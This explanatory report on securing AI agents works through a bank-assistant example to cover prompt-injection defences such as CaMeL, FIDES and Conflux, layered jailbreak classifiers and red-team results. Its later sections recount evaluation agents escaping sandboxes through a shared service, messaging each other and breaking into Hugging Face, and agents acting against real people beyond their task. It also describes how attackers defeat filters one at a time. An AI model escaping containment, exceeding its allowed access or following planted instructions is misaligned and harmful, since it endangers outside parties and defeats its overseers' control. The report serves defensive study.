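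The other proposition is that rules based only on people's identities and permissions can't determine which permitted action someone needs. Suppose a customer may both block her card and order a replacement. One day she has mislaid the card at home and wants it blocked for a few hours. Another day the card is worn out and she wants a new one. The people involved and their permissions are the same on both days, so the rules give the same result. She could indicate which action she wants by pressing a button, or a language model could interpret her message.

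A useful agent therefore needs software to determine which actions are allowed and a model or person to choose among them. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove only that neither kind of information is enough by itself. They don't claim that every mixed defence can be divided this neatly.

### Permission checks on retrieved documents

Retrieval can leak private information even if the model is safe, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, because a user may retrieve documents that she shouldn't see. The bank can prevent this by checking permissions before any text reaches the prompt:

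1. When software adds a letter to the index, it stores a list of the people and roles who may read the letter with each passage.
2. When a customer asks a question, the login service gives the search software her identity.
3. The software searches only the passages that she may read at that moment.
4. It adds the best matches to the prompt.

The search has to use the customer's permissions, not the assistant's, because the assistant's account can open every customer's letters and checking that account's permissions would block nothing. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with less authority tricks it into misusing its authority.

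If the permissions are correct, no wording of the question can make the assistant reveal another customer's letter, because the letter never reaches the model. This protects the letter much better than training the model to keep it secret. But the permission check does nothing about a hidden instruction in a document the customer is allowed to read, such as an invoice she uploaded. To limit the damage from such an instruction, the bank has to control the assistant's actions.

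### Sandboxes and reference monitors

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can use only the files and network connections an administrator has allowed. It is a common way to apply least privilege, the principle that each program should have only the permissions its task needs. For example, the assistant needs to reach the retrieval index and the payment software, but not the open internet.

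A sandbox can't distinguish a proper use of an allowed connection from an improper one. For example, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make the agent put confidential data in a plausible message.

A reference monitor checks the action that the model requests, not the model's reasons for requesting it. To issue a refund, for example, the model produces a request that names the payment tool, the card and the amount. The monitor compares this request with the bank's policy, and the payment software acts only if the policy allows the refund.

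*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program. Every route to a protected action must then pass through the monitor that enforces the security policy, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. The agent must be unable to change the monitor or its policy, and the monitor should be small so that it has fewer flaws for an attacker to exploit.

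Complete mediation is difficult because an agent may find an indirect route, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software. The bank must also put the check where the system can identify what the action does. An operating system can detect that the assistant sent data to the payment server, but unlike the payment software, it can't identify the data as a refund request or determine who would receive the refund.

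A request may look valid but come from the wrong source. A £240 refund to the customer's card looks the same to the monitor whether she asked for it or the model followed a hidden instruction in an invoice. The monitor can tell these requests apart only if the system tracks what led to each one.

### Separating the planner from the data

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted documents. A quarantined model reads those documents but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a program called an interpreter that carries out the privileged model's plan and applies security policies.

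Suppose a customer uploads an invoice and asks the assistant to refund the delivery charge to her card. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that reads the invoice, finds the delivery charge and refunds that amount.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the invoice, stores it as a variable and records where it came from.
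3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the delivery charge.
4. The interpreter records that the amount came from the invoice. It checks whether the bank's policy allows a refund based on such an amount, then either issues the refund or blocks it.

A hidden instruction in the invoice can't add a transfer to a stranger's account, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the invoice. Researchers call this control-flow integrity. If the program contains alternatives, such as different steps for small and large refunds, the invoice can influence which one runs, but it can't create a new one.

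The instruction can still make the quarantined model report a delivery charge of £4,000 instead of £4. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, because refunding the reported charge was part of the plan. The bank needs a policy, such as one that caps the refund at the delivery charge in its own records.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when several agents worked together. On 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the strongest models they tested, the average drop was 13.4 points.

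One reason for the loss is that the privileged model must write a program to handle data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and work out its format, while CaMeL needs the format described in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions for every tool before CaMeL performed reasonably well.

Using Python also makes security harder to ensure. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features such as exceptions, which can interrupt a program and send it down another path, make it hard to determine in advance where information will flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security, with limits on loops and explicit conditions for each branch.

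### Instructions that pass between agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The researchers also planted an instruction in the applicants' database to send the information to an outside email address.

The coordinating agent treated the database contents as untrusted and summarised them without letting them change its plan. But its program then put the summary in a message asking a notification agent to contact Julie. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so it sent the applicants' information to Julie and to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

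They also prove that in any group of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will lead one agent to pass that data to another as an instruction. The proof assumes that the agents can use one tool's result when calling another, as most useful agents can.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent's privileged model can't read the data, and the interpreter prevents the sender from putting tool results in the instruction channel. In the AgentDojo tests, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

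These tests support the claim that multi-CaMeL keeps planted instructions from adding steps. They used no policies on the data sent to tools, so they don't show how well a policy would catch a false refund amount.

### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control labels data and restricts where the data may go and what it may influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in FIDES, an agent that gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

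When an agent combines data, it also combines the labels. A summary of a trusted letter and an untrusted one is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one letter and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, the readers of the summary are

{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and all its details came from trusted data. Another allows a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. An organisation can also write a more flexible policy, such as one that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the message.

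An ordinary agent with such checks quickly loses the ability to act, because once it reads an untrusted email, all its later decisions are untrusted too. FIDES avoids much of this problem by replacing the email's text with the name of a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading its contents. FIDES hides data this way only when reading it would change the conversation's label. It plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes a whole program in advance.

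Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, before it opens the calendar. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the email and answer only yes or no. That answer carries one bit of information, too little for a new instruction, so the organisation may decide to let the planner act on it. But an email written to deceive can still produce the wrong answer.

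Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic planner that reads everything. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases the researchers considered misjudged, including some in which the agent took an action the policy allowed, such as sending a message without a link.

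The labels also matched the attacks unusually well, because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A bank has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will put an instruction.

The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each planner completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES with checks |
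|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four groups, the checks cut the basic planner's completion rate from 84 to 42 per cent. FIDES with checks reached 50 per cent. GPT-4o often had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic planner grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

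Even a better model can't complete every task under FIDES. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocked these payments, as the policy required, because the file was untrusted. The bank could exempt files from a known supplier, but anyone who took over the supplier's account could then use the exemption.

FIDES can also leak information. It tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but an outsider who can observe the agent's actions may learn something from their order. If the agent contacts a debt adviser only after reading about missed payments, the contact reveals something about the customer. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks because doing so would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading confidential data.

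### Permission from everyone who influenced an action

Conflux, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's own design, records the people who influenced an action instead of labelling data as trusted or untrusted. It allows the action only if every one of them has permission to take it under the organisation's existing access rules. If C is the set of people whose information influenced action a, and P(u, a) means that person u has permission for it, the rule is:

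allow a only if P(u, a) is true for every u in C.

In the Conflux example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ava chooses the action and the record, and Ben's report supplies the new status, so both influence the update. If both have permission to update customer records, Conflux allows the update. If Ben may write reports but not change records, Conflux blocks it, even if his report is accurate.

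CaMeL would write a program from Ava's request that reads the report, extracts the status and updates the record. Ben's report couldn't change which record is updated, and a policy would determine whether the status may come from a report. The strict FIDES policy would block the update if Ben's report were labelled untrusted. The organisation might make an exception if the quarantined model could answer only "open", "in progress" or "resolved". Conflux relies on Ben's existing permissions, so it doesn't require a judgement about whether his report is trustworthy in general.

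If Ben does have permission, a hidden instruction in his report might make the agent update a different customer's record. The central rule would allow this because Ben has permission to make such updates. Only Conflux's separate checks on an action's details could stop it.

Adding a person to C can never make more actions permissible, so the order in which an agent reads documents matters. Suppose Ava wants the agent to issue a refund and then summarise a letter from an outside supplier. If the agent reads the letter first, the supplier may count as an influence on the refund, in which case Conflux will block it. If the agent issues the refund first, it can do both tasks. Reordering doesn't help when the refund depends on the letter.

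### What the Conflux guarantee assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents anyone from using an agent to exceed their permissions if five assumptions hold. Every action with an outside effect must go through the check. The system must record everyone who influenced the action. That list can't be empty or include anyone unknown. The software must apply the rule correctly. It must also check permissions again immediately before acting, so that neither the action nor the policy can change in between.

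Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider their assumption about the record of influences the easiest to dispute. If Ava copies a fraudster's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as its author, the fraudster is missing from the record. The agent may then take an action that the fraudster had no right to request.

A record can also be accurate about every author and still be incomplete. Suppose an attacker controls the mail gateway between a supplier and the bank. The supplier sends a request for payment followed by a cancellation, and the attacker lets only the request through. The attacker has changed what the agent does without writing anything, so the guarantee doesn't apply unless the system also records whoever controls the gateway.

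An organisation that isn't sure who contributed to a document can list everyone who might have. This is safe but blocks useful work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording influence in 351 simulated cases. In 208 of them the task could be completed safely, in 48 an attack would succeed without protection, and in the other 95 the system should block the task.

| People the system checks | Average number | Safe tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
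|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have contributed | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did contribute | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Listing every possible contributor blocked 35 safe tasks, about 17 per cent, while Conflux blocked none when the records were accurate. The simulation contained no language model, so these figures exclude tasks that an agent would fail or refuse for other reasons.

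Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran Conflux on AgentDojo, but those runs only read data and attempted no changes, so they don't show whether a working version of Conflux would stop a harmful payment or how many real tasks it would block. The evidence for Conflux is mainly its proof and checks of small formal models, while CaMeL and FIDES have results from agents that could take harmful actions.

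### Labels that spread too far

The longer an agent works, the more labels it collects. A language model mixes everything in its input, and nobody can reliably trace which words affected its output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. After the bank's assistant has read letters from 20 people, any of those letters could have influenced its next answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion. Eventually every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

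In Conflux, label explosion leads to refusals, because everyone who influences an action must hold the necessary permission. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance of holding it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold it is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73 per cent, with three people and about 39 per cent with nine.

Researchers are looking for ways to remove labels that don't matter. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, then has the model answer again using only those messages. The new answer needs only their labels. This is safe because the second prompt doesn't contain the other messages, but the answer may be worse if the method left out something useful.

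*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much information each source contributed, removing a source to measure how the agent's actions change, or studying the model's internal processing to trace the influence directly. These estimates could make labels more precise. But a source with little influence on average might still change one important decision, and an attacker would try to make that happen.

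Organisations can also make deliberate exceptions. Declassification allows the release of selected confidential data, and endorsement lets an agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. For example, a bank employee might read an invoice and endorse it for one payment. Someone outside the model must authorise each exception, because if the agent could endorse documents itself, instructions in a malicious document could cause it to endorse that document.

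### Turning a wish into a policy

A reference monitor needs a precise policy, but people usually describe what they want in ordinary language. A manager at the bank might tell the assistant to help customers with refunds and avoid anything suspicious. Software can't enforce the second instruction until someone defines "suspicious" as something it can check, such as an amount over a limit.

Smartphone apps avoid part of this difficulty because each has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. But an agent's task can change with every message. For example, a customer who asks about a refund may then want to change her address, which requires different tools and limits.

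The formal policy translates the manager's wish correctly if both allow the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, nobody can check this directly, because the wish is ambiguous. Developers first have to define terms such as "sensitive" and "trusted website" for their system. They also need a reliable way to compare the policy with the wish, and a limit on how far the two may differ as the task changes.

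Another language model could write the policy. Villa and colleagues describe two systems that generate or adjust policies, Progent and Conseca. Progent lets users change the policy through their prompts, while Conseca uses a more structured process that divides the work between two agents. If a model writes the policy before anyone opens an untrusted document, an attacker can't use that document to influence the policy. But the model may still misunderstand the user, and most current methods for translating users' wishes into policies don't verify the result.

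Using a language model as the monitor is riskier than having it write a policy for ordinary software to enforce. The monitor would have to judge each action after reading text that an attacker might have written to mislead it, so its decisions would still depend on a model's resistance to manipulation. An employee can at least inspect a model-written policy before it takes effect, and the software can then enforce it consistently.

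Costa and colleagues warn that users tire of frequent requests to confirm actions, and that attackers can trick them into agreeing. The bank should therefore ask for approval only when its policy can't settle a decision, such as whether to issue a large refund based on a customer's document. The approval screen should show the actual amount and recipient from the payment request, because a summary written by the assistant could contain false details from the attacker.

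Explicit policies also make mistakes easier to correct. If the bank discovers that the assistant issued a £4,000 refund, an auditor can find the rule that allowed it. The bank can then lower the refund limit without permitting anything the policy blocked before, as long as the enforcement software works correctly. Retraining the model to refuse large refunds might lead it to allow other actions it used to refuse.

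## How much protection do several layers give together?

Every control described so far can fail, so an organisation will usually want more than one. The bank could train its assistant to ignore instructions in documents, scan each upload with a detector and have the payment software enforce a refund limit. Security engineers call this defence in depth. If one layer fails, another may still stop the attack. How much a second layer adds depends on how many attacks it stops that the first one misses.

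### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose an attack has to get past two layers, and each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks when tested alone. The share that gets past both is

share that the first layer misses × share of those that the second layer also misses.

The second number depends on how far the two layers share their weaknesses.

| Failures of the two layers | Attacks the second layer misses, among those that passed the first (%) | Attacks that pass both (%) | Chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds (%) |
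|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| Partly shared | 60 | 6 | 71 |
| Identical | 100 | 10 | 88 |

The last column treats the attempts as independent, so it understates the success of an attacker who learns from each refusal.

Testing the layers separately can't show which row applies, because each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks in all three rows. In the middle row, for example, the first layer misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. The second misses 60 of those and 40 of the 900 that the first stopped, so it also misses 100 in total. To measure the combined protection, a developer has to run many of the same attacks against both layers. With only 100 attacks, about ten would pass the first layer, too few to estimate reliably how many the second layer stops.

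Adding layers also blocks more requests from honest customers. If each of two layers wrongly blocks 1 per cent of ordinary requests, and these errors are independent, together they block 1.99 per cent. The bank could instead block a request only when both layers flag it. That would cut false alarms to 0.01 per cent, but an attacker would need to get past only one layer, and 19 per cent of attacks would succeed.

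### Why layers fail together

Two filters trained on the same collection of known jailbreaks may both miss a disguise that is not in it. Similarly, if the bank uses the same language model as both its assistant and the monitor that reviews the assistant's actions, wording that misleads the assistant will probably mislead the monitor too. A monitor from another company may not help much, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as they did when predicting their own success at programming.

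Layers can also depend on the same infrastructure. If one administrator's account can switch off both the upload detector and the refund limit, a thief who takes over that account can disable both, however different the two controls are.

Feedback can let an attacker defeat layers one at a time. Suppose two filters each independently let through one attack variant in 1,000. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about a million attempts on average. If the error message reveals which filter blocked the request, the attacker can find wording that gets past one filter, then keep it while working on the other. That takes about 2,000 attempts, if the attacker can change one part of the wording without undoing the other. *STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, describes the security of such pipelines as unclear because few researchers had tried to attack them.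 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an attack that optimised separately against a model and its guard and got past both. The bank can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request.

The people who test the layers can have the same blind spots as the people who built them. Shah and colleagues recommend a separate red team, a group inside or outside the company that attacks the system on the developer's behalf. They would also give the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser thresholds, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the team does.

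### Filters around a model that already refuses

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of layered safeguards for a language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two classifiers to a model that already refused many harmful requests. One checks the user's message, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The researchers trained both on example questions and answers that a language model produced from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They varied the examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks.

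Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the filters and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The classifiers had not trained on these attempts. The filters therefore missed about 5 per cent of the attacks that had beaten the model's own training, which is the second number in the multiplication above. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and refused another 0.38 per cent of real queries.

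That test used a fixed collection of attacks. In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an earlier, stricter version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a subject, and had not found one after more than 3,000 hours. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had triggered. Anthropic's later summary mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty programme.

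The design had a weakness that neither filter could fix alone, because one examined only the question and the other only the answer. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one disguise and 32 per cent with another. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

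Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. This raised the computing cost by half, so they looked for cheaper arrangements. The final version works in three steps:

1. As the model writes, a probe calculates a score from the activations in every layer. It smooths the score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't raise an alarm.
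2. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5 per cent of real traffic, the software sends the exchange to a separate language model that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier.
3. The software combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The probe reads activations the model has already produced, so it adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the probe needs about one twenty-thousandth of the computation of a small separate classifier.

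This arrangement saves money, but if the probe misses an attack, the second classifier never examines it. Developers can reduce this risk by setting the probe's threshold low, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers another check.

The table compares four versions. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Added computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Real queries refused (%) |
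|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

Computing overhead clearly fell by a large amount, to about 1 per cent in the final version, according to Anthropic. The improvement in protection is less certain because the testers found so few flaws. If the final version were no better than the one in the third row, the testers would still have had about a 48 per cent chance of finding at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts. Even at the first generation's rate, the chance would be about 12 per cent. The tests also used different guarded models, and the questions and rewards changed between some tests.

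The change in refusals also depends on which version is the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent of queries, but the rebuilt first generation refused only 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured whether their layers failed on the same attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although all of them were trained on similar examples. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they tested it on, which may slightly overstate the results. Still, adding a layer that reads activations to a text classifier seems to help more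 than adding a second text classifier.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours. Participants in the reward programme also found no jailbreak that made the two-stage version without a probe answer every question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

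### The effort needed to break layered safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though in some cases they now take much more effort to find. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, attributes the stronger protection to targeted investment, including separate classifiers and additional training, rather than to the models' greater ability. The protection is therefore narrow. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A company that adds filters for biological weapons shouldn't assume that they also protect against fraud.

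More recent results suggest that specialists can still get past strong safeguards. AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work become a poorer measure of protection once software can do much of the search for jailbreaks.

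Cost may be a better measure. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI's attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but all failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000. That is good protection against a casual attacker, but weaker evidence of protection against the criminal syndicates in RAND's scale, which can spend up to $1 million on one operation.

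### Which principles failed in eleven attacks on agents

These classifiers protect against harmful answers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real agent products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code, and classifies each attack by the security principles it violated. In most of them, planted text made an agent disclose private data or run commands.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
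|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moves only where the policy allows | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes through the reference monitor | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Untrusted text and agents can't change the controls | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | Security survives predictable mistakes by people | 2 |

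The counts depend on judgement. The written accounts of the cases add least privilege to one attack, and complete mediation and tamper resistance to another. Including these would raise their counts to seven, four and three, respectively.

Every attack violated at least two principles, but a single gap can violate both, so two independent layers did not necessarily fail each time. Claude Code, for example, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but it mistakenly exempted one. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to send out secret keys. The exemption gave the agent too much access and allowed an improper flow of data. Removing it would have blocked that route.

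The table also can't show how often each principle fails in general. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher's blog, which is also listed as an author affiliation on the paper. Nearly all of them demonstrate prompt injection, often to steal data, so it isn't surprising that the information flow principle failed every time. A set of attacks that used stolen passwords or software bugs would give different counts. The researchers also chose the cases to support their argument for system-level security and classified the attacks themselves. They had no comparable set of attacks that agents' controls had stopped.

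Estimating frequencies would require a random sample of incidents, or every incident from a defined period. The eleven cases do show that each kind of failure is possible in a real product. The bank could use them as a checklist. For instance, it might test whether a planted document can change the assistant's memory or settings, as happened in two of the cases.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

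An incident in July 2026 shows what can happen when developers remove some layers and rely on containment. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes meant to have no internet access. To measure their full ability, it disabled, for the test, some of the safeguards that its public products use. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they were looking for solutions to their test tasks.

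*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed. All three failures involved a shared service that supplied the agents with software packages:

- **Complete mediation.** OpenAI restricted the agents' direct connections, but the service could contact the internet on their behalf.
- **Information flow.** Agents in separate sandboxes could write to the service's storage, so they could exchange messages.
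- **Least privilege.** The agents needed the service only to fetch packages, but could use it to send requests anywhere on the internet.

Isolation from the internet and isolation between agents failed together in this case because both depended on the same service, so they were not independent layers. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

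Later tests suggest that the missing safeguards would have helped. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its public products made the models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI examined. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for.

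Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If each agent's chance of such an attack fell from 20 to 0.2 per cent, 1,000 independent runs would still have an 86 per cent chance of producing at least one.

Detection also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

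METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and they focused on how the agents worked together. They therefore did not independently assess how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings or whether its later repairs are adequate.

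### Defeated containment or incomplete containment?

On one reading, the incident shows that sufficiently capable models will defeat whatever contains them. After agents broke into the package service in June, OpenAI rebuilt it in early July and blocked the routes they had used. Within days, agents found another, previously unknown flaw. Containment consists of software, so a model that can find new flaws in software may find some in its own sandbox.

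The models have since become better at this. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident, had failed every time. Newer models may therefore be able to escape a sandbox that could contain those available in July.

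*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the other view, that OpenAI's containment was incomplete and its failure is therefore weak evidence of what complete containment could do. The agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, using login details that OpenAI had given them, without needing to exploit any flaw. Reaching the internet did require new flaws, but the route ran through a large, general-purpose service that all the agents could reach. A sandbox without that service would not have offered the same route.

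The incident can't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI didn't test a containment system that met all three principles. AISI's result doesn't settle it either, because a company network has to connect many people and programs, while a sandbox can be much smaller. It's unclear whether developers can make a sandbox small enough to secure while giving agents the access their work requires. The paper acknowledges that building and checking such a system is difficult.

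The first reading matters more in practice, because an organisation has to plan for flaws it hasn't found. That supports keeping some protection in the model as well. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. During training, some agents had received rewards for solving tasks by getting around restrictions. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from that unsolved group. Agents with tasks they could solve would have had less reason to look for a way out.

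In a separate incident at AISI, some agents with internet access for a cyber evaluation used it to act against real people, beyond the limits of their task. Better containment wouldn't have prevented this, because AISI had given them that access deliberately. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its evaluations, including monitoring agents while they work and tighter limits on internet access.

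OpenAI now requires two layers of network isolation for high-risk agents, one around each sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. The two network layers will fail independently only if no remaining service, administrator's account or shared software flaw can open both.

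## How do these controls fit into existing security management?

A control keeps working only if someone maintains it and acts on its warnings. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. Most large organisations already have a routine for assigning and checking this kind of work. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says organisations can manage risks to AI systems with methods similar to those they use for other software.

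### The assistant in the bank's security cycle

Security management is a cycle. An organisation lists what it has to protect, assesses the risks, chooses controls and gives each control an owner. It then monitors the controls, responds to incidents and has auditors check the results, which feed into the next risk assessment.

The bank's inventory probably already lists the servers and databases behind the customer assistant. The table adds the assets that come with AI.

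| Asset | What the inventory should record | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version, supplier and location of every copy | Platform team |
| Training and test sets | Version, origin and the models that used them | Data scientists |
| Prompts written by the bank | Current text, earlier versions and who may change them | Assistant's development team |
| Retrieval index | Source collections, access rules and embedding model | Assistant's development team |
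| Agent identities | Permissions, expiry dates and the person responsible | Security team |

The first version of this list will omit some AI systems. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft, warn that suppliers increasingly build AI into existing products, where buyers may not notice it. For example, an update to the bank's email software might add a summarising tool that reads every message. Megas and colleagues also suggest separating the network traffic of AI tools from that of employees and ordinary automated programs, which could reveal a tool nobody had listed.

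The bank then assesses the risk. Suppose it expects hidden instructions in documents to cause five false refunds a year, averaging £4,000 each, for an expected annual loss of £20,000. If an employee must approve every refund above £500 and always catches the false ones, the expected loss falls to at most £2,500 a year.

The figure of five is the least reliable number here. Someone who finds a working prompt injection can post it online, and 200 people might use it in a week. The loss would then be £800,000 without the rule and up to £100,000 with it. The bank should therefore assess a bad year as well as an average one, and might also cap the assistant's total daily refunds.

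The payments team would own the approval rule because it runs the software that enforces the rule. The remaining risk also needs an owner, perhaps the head of customer service, who decides what the assistant is for and can stop it issuing refunds altogether. An auditor can check the rule by requesting a test refund of £501 and searching the past quarter's records for refunds above the limit that nobody approved.

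### What ISO/IEC 27002 already covers

Many organisations choose security controls from the international standard ISO/IEC 27002. OWASP compared its AI controls with those in the standard, and the table shows four of the results.

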